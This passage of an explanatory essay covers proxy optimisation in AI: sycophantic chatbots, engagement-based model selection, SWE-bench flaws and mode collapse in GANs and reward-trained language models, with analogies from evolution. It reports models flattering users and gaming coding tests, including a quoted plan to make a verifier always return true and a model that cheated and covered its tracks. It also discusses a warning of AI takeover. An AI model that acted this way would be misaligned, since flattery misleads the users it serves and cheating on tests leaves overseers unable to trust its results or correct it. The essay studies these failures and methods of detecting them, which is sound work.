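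Nobody had judged who was at fault in these private conflicts, so some of the extra confidence may have been justified. In two further experiments, participants imagined themselves in disputes where readers of an online forum had found the person in the wrong, so that explanation doesn't apply. The effects were larger, with willingness to make amends falling by 28% and 21%.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 people. Those who discussed personal matters with a sycophantic chatbot every other day found the conversations more helpful than those who used a neutral one. But they were slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they did not spend less time with them. In a separate experiment, 500 people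 tried unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one.

In both studies, ratings collected at the end of a chat would have favoured the sycophantic chatbot. They would not have measured its negative effects on how people judged their own conduct and their friends.

### Return visits as a measure

Chatbot companies also measure whether people come back. A full A/B test takes time and needs many users. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for Meta to predict the test's result without exposing anyone to the new model. The method uses a classifier trained on past conversations to predict whether the user would start a new session within six hours. The classifier scores a candidate model's answers to 4,832 fixed examples. A formula combines that score with a few other facts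 about the candidate to predict the change in engagement over a seven-day trial.

The full formula worked fairly well, making 75 definite predictions across 113 later comparisons. The trial showed a clear change in the predicted direction in 58 of these, and in the opposite direction in none. The classifier's score alone gave 72 definite predictions, of which 24 were right and 31 were in the wrong direction. All 31 of those were comparisons between old and new models in different capability tiers. Even for engagement, then, the six-hour score reliably predicted the direction of change only between models of similar ability.

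Engagement may not reflect what users need. Someone who gets a complete answer to a tax question may not return that day, while someone whose answer left out a form may be back in two hours. Under the six-hour label, only the second would count as a success. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the label cannot separate users who return because the assistant helped from those who return because it did not, and they warn that "engagement is not user welfare". They say the prediction should help decide which models to try on users, but should never decide whether a model is released.

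That restriction helps less than it seems to, because Meta's team still uses the predictions to choose among versions of a model saved during training and among sets of instructions. This is best-of-n selection, so the models that reach human reviewers will already be skewed towards whatever brings people back. The reviewers can correct for this only if they have separate evidence of whether the conversations did people good.

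### Passing tests without solving the problem

A coding model can pass automatic tests by exploiting how they work, although such tests seem safer than ratings because nobody can flatter them. Raising a score in a way the designers did not intend is usually called *reward hacking*. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes a model's written reasoning on one task: "We can circumvent verify to always return true."

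METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so much in testing that METR could not properly measure its ability. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to cover its tracks. Its rate of cheating was the highest yet recorded for a publicly tested model. METR normally reports a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. For this model, the figure ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating, and METR considered none of the values reliable.

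A code change can also pass its tests without cheating and still not be good enough to use. SWE-bench Verified, the best-known test of coding models, consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. A model has to change the project's code so that a set of tests it cannot see will pass. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that maintainers of such projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. ("PRs" are pull requests, or proposed changes.) Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI contributions, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.

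If that share held generally, a model that scored 60% would solve about 30% of the problems to the maintainers' satisfaction. METR does not conclude that the models could not do better, because they had no chance to get comments and revise their work, as a human programmer normally would. The models also dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so newer ones may do better.

### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

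OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, and developers routinely quoted their scores on it when they released a model. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting its scores and advised others to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

Many tests reject correct work. OpenAI's engineers audited 138 problems that one of its earlier models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the problem never mentioned. In one case, a correct solution failed unless it named a function "get_annotation". Other tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

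These faults affect about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so the highest score a model could honestly earn is about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%.

The second reason is that models had been trained on some of the answers. This can happen without anyone cheating, because the problems come from public code that many developers use for training. Every leading model OpenAI checked could reproduce parts of some problems or solutions from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning recalled a parameter from the project's release notes that the tests required but the problem did not. Those 31 problems make up 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months.

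Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the test of that name "Flawed". Epoch, a research group, runs the test itself, with the internet cut off and each project's later history deleted so that models cannot look up the human solution. These steps prevent copying during the test but cannot remove what a model remembers from training. OpenAI switched to a newer public test, SWE-bench Pro, where it found less memorisation. It also recommends problems that experts write privately, which cost more and need replacing if they leak.

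### Whether gaming scores leads to something worse

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, warned at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Forbes Australia, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026). He argues that this training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. A model that has learned to do whatever scores well might eventually take control of the grading, or of the people who do it, to get the highest score.

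In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan give reasons to doubt the timetable. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that how quickly people and organisations change will determine most of its effects. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Taking over a society would be an extremely open-ended task, so skill at beating software tests may be a poor predictor of the ability to do it.

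There is strong evidence for the first part of Christiano's argument, that models learn to game their grading. The evidence that this would lead to a takeover within three years is much weaker, and the probability of a takeover cannot be estimated from how often models cheat on coding tasks. Training for a score also does not always make a model worse. In experiments by Shapira and colleagues, selection made answers more truthful wherever the reward favoured truth. Kapoor and colleagues' argument is least reassuring where companies quickly give AI agents broad access to their systems, because slow-moving institutions are then no longer an obstacle.

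### Checks before release

Before training, a team can check the reward model it intends to use by scoring pairs of answers that differ in one respect, such as agreeing with a mistake or correcting it. If the wrong answer scores higher, training will probably make answers like it more common. After training, the team can ask the model the same factual questions with and without a user's mistaken opinion attached, and count how often the opinion changes the answer. The previous model's results on the same questions give a baseline.

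If thumbs ratings were part of the reward, the company needs other evidence to decide whether to release the assistant. It can have independent readers judge a sample of conversations, or ask users a week later whether the advice turned out well.

Averages can hide harm to a small group. If a model mistreats 2% of users, a team needs to read about 150 random conversations to have a 95% chance of finding one with a mistreated user. The team can find such harm more efficiently by repeating the same request with different details about the user, such as signs of loneliness or dependence on the chatbot, and comparing the answers. These requests should resemble the training conversations, because Williams and colleagues' models misbehaved in that kind of conversation.

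For automatic tests, people should read the runs with suspiciously high scores. METR did this with an earlier OpenAI model, o3, in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). When it found cheating on a task, it read every run of that task and found many more attempts. Most of these had not produced high scores, because a lot of cheating fails. On tasks scored only as pass or fail, no score stands out, so METR had another model flag suspicious runs. Both methods raised many false alarms, so a person has to check the runs they flag. The team should then report the score with and without the doubtful runs, and ask experienced programmers whether they would accept a sample of the passing work.

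Finally, before the team sees the results, it should decide who can stop the release and on what grounds. OpenAI's testers had noticed that something was off, but the company had no rule that gave their impressions any weight against good A/B test results. A tester's doubt can delay the release for a few days while someone reads more conversations and tries to work out what the tester noticed.

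## Keeping variety in a generative model

A chatbot that tells every user the same good joke can pass any check that judges answers one at a time. Researchers first saw this kind of collapse in variety in image generators, years before chatbots were common.

### Generative adversarial networks

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the generative adversarial network (GAN) in 2014. It consists of two models that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into, say, a picture. The discriminator looks at a picture x and estimates the probability D(x) that it came from the real training data. Both models work on the same quantity:

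average of log D(x) over real pictures + average of log(1 − D(x)) over generated pictures

Training adjusts the discriminator to raise this quantity and the generator to lower it. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that in the ideal solution, the generator's pictures have exactly the same distribution as the real ones, so the discriminator's best answer is always 50%. A collapsed generator is therefore not a solution to the game as a whole.

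In practice, training alternates between the two models. While the discriminator stays fixed, the generator can change only the second average, which is lowest when every picture is the one the discriminator rates most likely to be real. Suppose D is 0.6 for one particular cat and 0.5 for every other picture. A generator that always draws that cat brings the second average down to −0.92, but one that draws it half the time reaches only −0.80. When the discriminator is next trained, it learns that this cat is usually fake, and the generator then switches to another picture.

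Luke Metz and colleagues demonstrated this in 2016 with data simple enough to plot, eight small clusters of points spaced evenly around a circle. An ordinary GAN produced points near one cluster, moved to another when the discriminator learned to reject them, and never covered all eight at once. Metz and colleagues addressed this with *unrolling*, which simulates several further updates of the discriminator before each change to the generator and uses the simulated discriminator to evaluate the generator. Putting every point in one cluster no longer works, because the simulated discriminator has already learned to reject points there. The unrolled GAN covered all eight clusters, but each update required extra computation.

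Martin Arjovsky and colleagues changed the score in 2017. In their Wasserstein GAN, a critic gives each picture a number instead of a probability, and the numbers for two pictures may not differ by more than the distance between them. The largest possible gap between the critic's average for real pictures and its average for generated ones then equals the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance the generated points must move to match the real ones. If the circle of clusters has a radius of 2, a generator stuck on one cluster is about 2.5 from the data, while one that covers seven of the eight is only about 0.36 away, so each added cluster improves the score. With a fixed critic, one output still scores highest, but developers can train this critic almost to its best before each change to the generator, which gives the generator less chance to exploit an outdated critic. Arjovsky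 and colleagues saw no mode collapse in their experiments.

Most image generators now use diffusion, which builds a picture by removing noise in steps and needs no discriminator. Loss of variety has returned where developers train these models further on a preference score. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues describe models that score well but converge on a single style or overexpose every image. In *DiverseGRPO*, Liu, Huang and colleagues trace part of the problem to scoring each image separately.

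### Why reward training needs only one answer

Language models trained on a reward have the same weakness. As in the earlier example of baby names, a model can reach the highest average reward by always giving the same best answer. If several answers tie for best, the model can vary among them without lowering its average reward, but it earns no extra reward for doing so.

Training can destroy variety even when several answers earn the same top reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) attributes this to the model getting more practice at the answers it already gives often. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of two answers, and let a₁ and a₂ be their *advantages*, meaning each answer's reward minus the model's current average reward. In a simple model with one adjustable number per answer, log(p₁/p₂) changes at the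 rate p₁a₁ − p₂a₂. If the advantages are equal and positive, the ratio shifts further towards the more common answer.

Suppose a model gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another correct answer 20%, and a wrong answer 50%. Correct answers get a reward of 1 and the wrong one gets 0. The split between the two correct answers starts at 60:40. By the time training has cut the wrong answer's probability to 1%, the formula gives a split of about 83:17, although the reward favoured neither.

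Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable under this objective. In the example, collapse continues but keeps slowing, because the advantage of a correct answer shrinks as wrong answers disappear. If all possible answers earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the formula would predict no change. Real language models also use the same parameters for every answer, so training on one affects the others in ways the simple model leaves out.

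### What a KL penalty protects

Developers often add a KL penalty to limit overoptimisation, and the penalty also affects variety. As in the sycophancy example, the best solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β), where β is the weight of the penalty, and rescales the results so they sum to 1.

Suppose the starting model gives two answers 60% and 40% of the time, the first earns 0.1 more reward, and β is 0.05. The first answer's probability is multiplied by e², or about 7.39, relative to the second. The ratio between them becomes 0.6 × 7.39 to 0.4, so the first answer's share rises to about 92% and the second's falls to 8%. If the rewards are equal, both answers have the same multiplier, so the shares stay at 60% and 40%. The table gives the first answer's share for other values of β.

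| Penalty weight β | First answer earns 0.1 more | Equal rewards | Second answer earns 0.1 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 60% | 58% |
| 0.25 | 69% | 60% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 92% | 60% | 17% |
| 0.01 | over 99.99% | 60% | under 0.01% |

Two papers draw opposite conclusions from this formula. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, train one model to insert subtle mistakes into mathematical reasoning and another to catch them. They prove that a KL penalty prevents the first model from collapsing, because a positive starting probability times an exponential is never zero. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the usual objective is constructed so that even training that works perfectly produces a narrow model.

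Both papers use the same mathematics but define collapse differently. For Juneja and colleagues, a model has not collapsed as long as every answer remains possible. GX-Chen and colleagues require all the good answers to have a high probability. With β = 0.01 and a reward gap of 0.1 in favour of the first answer, the second would still appear about once in 33,000 attempts. That meets Juneja and colleagues' definition, but hardly any user would see the second answer. Juneja and colleagues also note that a very small penalty concentrates the model on its highest-scoring answers. The stricter definition is therefore more useful to someone who wants variety in practice.

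By that definition, GX-Chen and colleagues are right about unequal rewards. They describe β = 0.001 as a common setting, at which a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-scoring answer about 10⁴³ times as likely as one that was equally common to begin with. Reward models give scores with many decimal places, so exact ties are rare and noise alone can decide which answer survives.

The argument is weaker when rewards are equal, as is normal in mathematics and programming, where every correct answer earns 1. The optimum then keeps the starting proportions among correct answers. A ratio of 99 to 1 stays at 99 to 1 whatever the value of β, so the penalty neither creates nor removes variety.

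Training can still do worse than the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small language model to output either 1 or 2, rewarding both equally. They used ordinary KL penalties of various strengths, and in all runs but one the model ended up producing only one of the numbers. Most of these runs settled on 1, which the starting model preferred, and the rest on 2. The formula preserves the original preference for 1, so it cannot explain the runs that ended with only 2s. Those runs fit the feedback that Sinha and colleagues describe, in which one answer gains a lead by chance and training enlarges it.

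### How to measure variety

A tester has to draw many answers to the same request and decide which differences matter. If people or another model can sort the answers into kinds, a useful summary is the *effective number* of kinds, calculated as e raised to the entropy of their shares. Three equally common kinds give an effective number of 3. Shares of 80%, 10% and 10% give only 1.9, because most answers are of one kind.

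For longer texts, researchers often convert each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculate the average distance between the embeddings. Counting different words and phrases is easier but can mislead, because a model can tell much the same story in different words. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found that training raised one model's variety of wording in stories from 0.23 to 0.80, while its variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

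The number of samples matters too. If 3% of answers should be of some rare kind, a set of 16 samples will contain none of them 61% of the time, and a set of 100 will contain none 5% of the time. A comparison of two models should also use the same prompts and sampling settings for both, and check quality separately, because a model that writes nonsense can score high on diversity.

### Where language models lose variety

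Karouzos and colleagues followed an open model, Olmo 3, through its training. The starting model had learned only to predict text. Developers then trained it on example answers, then on comparisons between better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning that rewarded checkable success. The "Think" version learned from reasoning examples written by two other models. The "Instruct" version started from the Think model after its training on examples, and continued with examples from a wider range of sources. "RL-Zero" skipped the examples and comparisons. The table shows the change in variety of meaning, as a percentage of the starting model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

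| Version | Example answers | Comparisons | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Think lost most of its variety by copying two similar teachers, before any reward or comparison entered the training. Training Instruct on broader examples brought some variety back, but training on comparisons then removed a large part of it, leaving Instruct about as narrow as Think. RL-Zero kept nearly all of its variety, partly because it learned less. It solved only 50–61% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, against 93% for Think.

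On GSM8K, the loss was much larger than the averages suggest. Reinforcement learning removed 37% of Instruct's original variety there, more than any other stage after the example answers. This stage had no KL penalty, so the penalty cannot have caused the loss. Leaving the penalty out doesn't reliably cause a collapse either, since the same method slightly increased Think's variety on most tasks. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think had so little variety left to lose that this training could only make it explore.

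The comparisons can narrow a model's output because people prefer familiar text. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. Raters tended to find an answer more helpful if a model trained only to predict text gave it a higher probability. They represent this preference as a bonus of α times the logarithm of the answer's starting probability. With a KL penalty of weight β, the optimum then raises each starting probability to the power 1 + α/β.

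In the 60:40 example, if the answers are equally good and α equals β, the shares become proportional to 0.6² and 0.4², or 69% and 31%. If α is nine times β, they become 98% and 2%. A slight preference for familiar answers can therefore cause a loss of variety that equal rewards would prevent.

However, equally correct answers can differ in quality. A plainly worded answer may be both more typical and easier to use, so some of what Zhang and colleagues call bias could be sound judgement. Their measurements also show that ratings cause only part of the loss of variety. In poems by Tulu, an open model with 70 billion parameters, a diversity score fell from 45.4% to 20.8% after training on example answers, and then to 10.8% after training on comparisons between answers, so about 70% of the loss came before the comparisons.

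### Whether different models give the same answers

If one company's model becomes repetitive, switching to another won't help users if it repeats the same things, and *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that other models do. In its best-known example, 25 models each responded 50 times to a request for a metaphor involving time. The paper described the answers as forming two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver.

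Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models and had another model label what each answer compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the answers and weavers in 13.6%, less often than sculptors or pickpockets. In 2,150 of the original study's answers, from 43 models, rivers appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the answers form one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, rather than two clusters.

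This corrects the description but hardly makes the models look more varied. Much of the variety in the newer answers came from models that offered several metaphors to choose from. Among the 617 answers that settled on a single metaphor, 85% used a river, and the effective number of metaphors was 1.9.

Their objections to the wider claim are stronger. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. The original paper counted two answers as converging if their embeddings had a similarity above 0.8, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20–32% of pairs with clearly different ideas passed that threshold because they answered the same prompt. The original pairs passed two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. Neither study asked people to answer the same prompts. Many people would probably compare time to a river too, and without their answers nobody can tell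 whether the models are unusually uniform.

### Training on a model's own output

A similarly named problem, *model collapse*, can occur without a reward or rater. It arises when developers train a model on text that an earlier model wrote, then train another on that model's text, and so on. Karouzos and colleagues cite 2024 work by Shumailov and others in which rare kinds of output gradually disappeared over such rounds.

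Sampling causes this loss of variety. If a model gives some answer 1% of the time, a sample of 100 answers has a 37% chance of not including it. A new model that copies the proportions in that sample will then never give the answer, and training on its samples cannot restore it. Rare answers are much more likely to vanish this way than common ones.

Under a KL penalty, an unlikely answer stays possible, and a developer can make it common again by changing the reward. After model collapse, however, lost answers return only if they come from another source, so developers need to keep the original human text in the training data. Narrowing from reward training can also combine with narrowing from copying. Think's example answers came from other models, and if reward training had already narrowed those models, Think would have inherited that narrowness. But Think's training involved a single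 round of copying, while Shumailov and colleagues studied repeated rounds.

### When a loss of variety is harmless

When a model stops making many different mistakes, its output becomes less varied, but that loss is not worth reversing. Karouzos and colleagues separated this loss from the rest by measuring variety again among correct answers only. On an instruction-following test, 83% of the loss remained, so most of it was real narrowing. The figure was 57–64% for mathematics. On two programming tests, it was 38% and under 10%, so most of the loss there came from removing errors.

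Narrowing among correct answers may not matter either, if the user needs only one. It matters more when someone runs a model many times and takes the most common answer. On GSM8K, taking a majority vote among 16 attempts raised the starting model's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Think's by 0.4. Think was still well ahead after voting, because its accuracy on a single attempt was 93%, compared with 56% for the starting model. Voting made every model worse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, because the most common answer was often the misconception.

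A model with less varied output can lose its lead when only one of several attempts has to succeed. On one programming test, Think solved 87.7% of problems at the first attempt and Instruct solved 81.2%. With 16 attempts, Think solved 95.7% and Instruct solved 98.2%. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a frequent result of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, which improves success at the first attempt but often reduces it over many attempts.

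For creative writing, whether the trained model is better depends on how many people use it. An AI judge preferred stories by Think and Instruct to the starting model's more than 97% of the time, although the trained models' stories were 63% less varied in meaning. Someone who wants one bedtime story is better off with a trained model, but a magazine that receives a thousand stories written with it may not be.

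Variety also matters when the output is training data. Zhang and colleagues had models write 1,000 mathematics questions and then trained smaller models on them. Average accuracy on three tests fell from 32.8% to 30.6% when the questions came from separate, identical requests, but rose to 36.1% when the set was more varied.

Loss of variety is hardest to excuse on contested questions. The Think model lost 78% of its variety on prompts about values and controversial topics. A reader who gets one reasonable answer cannot tell which other reasonable answers the model no longer gives. The diversity score doesn't identify them either, so a tester has to list the main positions beforehand and count how often each appears.

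### Asking for several answers at once

The easiest remedy is to change the prompt. In verbalized sampling, the user asks for several responses with a probability for each, such as five jokes about coffee. Zhang and colleagues reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any prompt, so it repeats one particular joke when asked for a single joke but gives five different jokes when asked for a list of five.

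They report that this made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one piece at a time. They also asked people to rate pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the gain came from asking for a list. Asking for probabilities too helped more with poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found little benefit from probabilities on simple questions with many valid answers. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, a plain request covered 92.8% of the valid ones, compared with 87.2% for a request with probabilities. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%. A user can therefore start with a plain list and add probabilities if the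 results are still too alike.

Some researchers doubt that changing the request is enough. *Artificial Hivemind* concluded that developers must change the training, after a different way of sampling words had failed to help much. Karouzos and colleagues concluded much the same because Think's answers were no more varied when they suppressed its written reasoning. But neither test asked the model for several answers. When Zhang and colleagues did so with Tulu after its training on comparisons, its poems kept much of the starting model's variety. Their diversity score was about 30%, against 10.8% for single requests and 45.4% for the starting model.

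Lists take longer to generate, and smaller models write somewhat worse when they produce several pieces at once. An app that shows only one answer must choose from the list at random, because if it always shows the most probable item, users will again see the same few answers.

### Changing the reward or the training data

Developers can instead correct the reward. GX-Chen and colleagues set a threshold for a good answer and adjust the rewards of all answers above it to offset differences in their starting probabilities. In the 60:40 example with equal rewards and β = 0.05, the rarer answer gets an extra 0.05 × log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.02, and the optimum becomes 50:50. The change takes two lines of code, and in the experiment with the numbers 1 and 2, many runs learned to give both about equally often.

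The gains on realistic tasks were smaller. On creative questions, the better version of the method produced an average of 4.62 distinct answers per question, compared with 3.96 and 3.88 for two standard methods, with a standard error of about 0.25 on each figure. The answers were no more varied in meaning. In a search for possible drug molecules, the method found about 4% more high-scoring ones, but their structures were no more varied.

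This correction most strongly rewards answers that the starting model rarely wrote. If the reward comes from a reward model, its scores are least reliable on those answers, so the method could reinforce errors as well as good ideas. It is safer where a program can check each answer.

Sinha and colleagues divide each answer's reward by its share of the current batch. Suppose six of eight attempts give answer A and two give answer B, and both are correct. Each A then earns 1/0.75 = 1.33 and each B earns 1/0.25 = 4, so each answer totals 8. In theory, the model ends up giving each answer in proportion to its reward. In a small test with four equally good regions on a grid, ordinary training settled on one region, while this method found all four.

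Proportional sampling can produce mostly mediocre answers when there are many of them. If one excellent answer scores 1 and a hundred mediocre ones score 0.1 each, the excellent answer appears only 9% of the time. The method also requires a way to tell when two attempts give the same answer. This is easy for a number or a molecule, but two essays almost never match word for word, so the developer first has to decide which essays count as alike.

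*Distribution matching* trains a model towards a target, such as an even spread over all good answers. In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual KL divergence rewards a model for settling on the first good solution it finds, so they propose a distribution-matching method instead. GX-Chen and colleagues disagree about the cause, showing that reversing the roles of the two models in the KL penalty can also give a narrow result, depending on β and the rewards. A target does not guarantee variety in practice either. In the grid test, a matching method called FlowRL settled on one region, as ordinary training did.

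Much of the loss can occur before any reward is involved, so developers may gain more by changing the example answers. Karouzos and colleagues advise against copying only one or two teacher models. Their evidence comes from comparing two versions that also differed in other ways. Both ended up about equally narrow, so broader examples may only delay the loss unless the later stages change too. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) proposes annotations as another remedy. A developer who cannot retrain a model can still measure how much variety returns when the model is asked for a list, and needs to change the training only if that is less than users need.

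## Using selection instead of a fixed measure

The remedies so far keep a written score but change its weights, limit how hard the system optimises it, or add a reward for variety. Living things evolved without such a score. Birds, for example, can fly, find food and survive most winters, though nobody specified what they should be good at. A designer might hope to get equally sound results by dropping the score and letting variants compete.

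### Why selection might give robust results

Natural selection happens whenever organisms copy themselves, the copies vary, and some variants leave more copies than others. It has no written objective, so there is no gap between wording and intention to exploit. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) compares reproduction to a sieve that very different organisms can pass through. Some get energy from sunlight and others from iron or ammonia. Insects, birds, bats and extinct reptiles each evolved their own kind of wing.

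Selection also tests the whole organism, whereas in the model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, an optimiser depletes whatever the proxy leaves out. A hare that gained speed by weakening its immune system would soon die of an infection, even if no biologist had measured its immunity. The conditions of selection also change. When soot darkened English trees in the nineteenth century, birds overlooked dark peppered moths and ate the pale ones, so dark moths became common. Pale moths became common again when the air became cleaner, but only because some had survived.

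Training on a reward gives no bonus for being different, but selection sometimes favours a trait when it is rare, which biologists call negative frequency-dependent selection. Male side-blotched lizards, for example, have orange, blue or yellow throats. Orange males take mates from blue ones, blue males guard their mates against yellow ones, and yellow males sneak into the territories of orange ones. Whenever one colour becomes common, the colour that beats it gains, so all three can persist.

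Finally, the choosers are also under selection, like the peahen in the earlier example. John and colleagues expect this to favour signals that are hard to fake. Some of these signals depend physically on good health, and others are a greater burden on a weak animal than on a strong one. Suppose an ornament brings a male three extra offspring, but the effort of growing it means two fewer offspring for a healthy male and four fewer for a sick one. Only the healthy male gains by growing it. Biologists disagree about how often this explanation holds. Some treat it as a scientific principle and others as a mistake, and their conclusions often depend on which parts of the system they assume have already stopped changing.

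### Whether fitness is a target

People often say that natural selection optimises *fitness*, roughly the number of offspring a variant leaves. Writers on AI risk have debated this claim on online forums because some of them use evolution as a warning. They argue that selection favoured reproduction yet produced people who use contraception, so training an AI on one goal may produce an AI that pursues another.

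Their opponents deny that fitness was ever the target. Selection favoured dark moths and later pale ones, and fitness only measures how strongly it favoured each. Selection can even lower average fitness. A bush that grows a trunk shades its neighbours, so trees replace bushes. Once every plant has a trunk, they shade one another and produce less fruit than the bushes did. On this view, people have not abandoned any target, because they still have the mixture of desires that selection gave them, for sex, children and much else. Foragers limited the size of their families long before modern contraception, often by killing or neglecting infants.

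Defenders of the warning reply that the favoured traits did not change at random. In both periods, the successful moths were the ones that birds failed to see. A program that learns the board game Go by playing against itself also abandons a tactic when its opponents learn to counter it, but its objective is still to win. And although people have kept their old desires, those desires now lead to fewer children than they used to, which is enough to support the warning.

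The defenders are right that something stays constant while the favoured traits change, but it is only a count of descendants, with no further goal behind it. A moth cannot cheat its way to high fitness, because leaving more descendants makes its fitness higher. The proxies are the organisms' own cues and desires, which usually led to offspring but can fail. Selection is also reliable only at producing things that leave descendants, so someone who wanted fruit from the bushes would not be satisfied with the trees.

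### Runaway selection

The biologist Ronald Fisher described in 1930 how a preference can keep a signal growing after it has stopped indicating quality. Suppose most peahens already prefer long tails. A short-tailed male has a 50% chance of surviving to breed and then finds one mate on average. A long-tailed male has a 40% chance but finds two. Short-tailed males therefore average 0.5 matings and long-tailed males 0.8, so a hen that picks a long-tailed male will probably have more grandchildren, even though her sons are less likely to survive to breed.

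A hen that chooses a long-tailed male tends to have sons with his tail and daughters with her preference. The genes for both therefore spread together, and each makes the other more advantageous. If long-tailed males keep finding two mates each, tails can lengthen until only 25% of these males survive to breed, when the extra deaths cancel the extra matings. A hen that ignored tails and chose a sturdier male would have sons that few other hens wanted. John and colleagues compare her to Princeton University, which tried to stop grade inflation on its own. Other universities did not follow, students began to rank Princeton lower, and it dropped the policy.

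Whether this is a proxy failure depends on the goal. In a published comment on the article by John and colleagues, Nonacs argues that a peahen's true goal is successful offspring, and that a beautiful son is successful. John and colleagues accept this as a valid description of the individual hen, but ask the reader to imagine a second population on another island, where a predator catches any male with an unusually long tail. These birds would waste less energy on display and have higher average fitness. The individual bird's interest can therefore differ from the population's, and selection among individuals does not reliably realign them.

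### Signals that escalate

A signal can also escalate without an inherited preference for it if the two sides have conflicting interests. McCoy and Haig (2020) call this the *proxy treadmill*. One side finds an easier way to produce the signal, the other demands more of it or adds a new test, and the cycle repeats.

Many female birds prefer red males. The red comes from carotenoids, pigments that birds get from food, so a deep red could show that a male eats well and is healthy. *Microstructures amplify carotenoid plumage signals in tanagers* describes males whose feathers have tiny structures that make the red look deeper without extra pigment. The paper suggests that such structures gradually weakened the link between colour and quality, which favoured females that also judged males on something else.

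McCoy and Haig's main example is early pregnancy. A temporary gland in the ovary produces the progesterone that a pregnancy needs at first. The mother's luteinising hormone sustains this gland for a while, then declines. The embryo makes a similar hormone, chorionic gonadotropin, which can take over and is detectable in the mother's blood as early as six days after fertilisation. If there is too little of this hormone, the gland breaks down and the pregnancy ends.

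*Selfish evolution of placental hormones* (Keegan and Patten, 2022) summarises McCoy and Haig's explanation, in which the embryo has to pass an exam. Pregnancy is demanding, so a mother gains if her body ends it early when the embryo is weak, and her body uses the embryo's hormone as a proxy for its quality. Suppose healthy embryos make 10 units, weak ones make 6, and a pregnancy needs 8 to continue. If a mutation that doubles production spreads, weak embryos make 12 and pass. Mothers that respond less to the hormone now have an advantage. Once a pregnancy needs 16 units, healthy embryos, which now make 20, pass and weak ones fail again. The exam works as well as it did at the start, but every embryo has to make twice as much hormone to pass.

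According to John and colleagues, repeated rounds of this have left human embryos making enormous quantities of the hormone. The hormone has also acquired mutations that make it last longer in the mother's blood.

Keegan and Patten propose another process that could have contributed. The distinctive parts of the two hormones come from neighbouring genes, which a child usually inherits together. Suppose one version of this pair makes mothers produce less hormone and embryos produce more. In a mother with one copy, embryos that inherit the pair can make up for the shortage, while the others are more likely to die. The pair can spread even though it makes pregnancies fail and helps neither mothers nor children. They calculate that if every embryo without the pair dies, a rare pair can spread as long as it reduces the lifetime number of offspring of mothers who carry it by less than half. A mother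 can often conceive again soon after an early loss, which limits this reduction.

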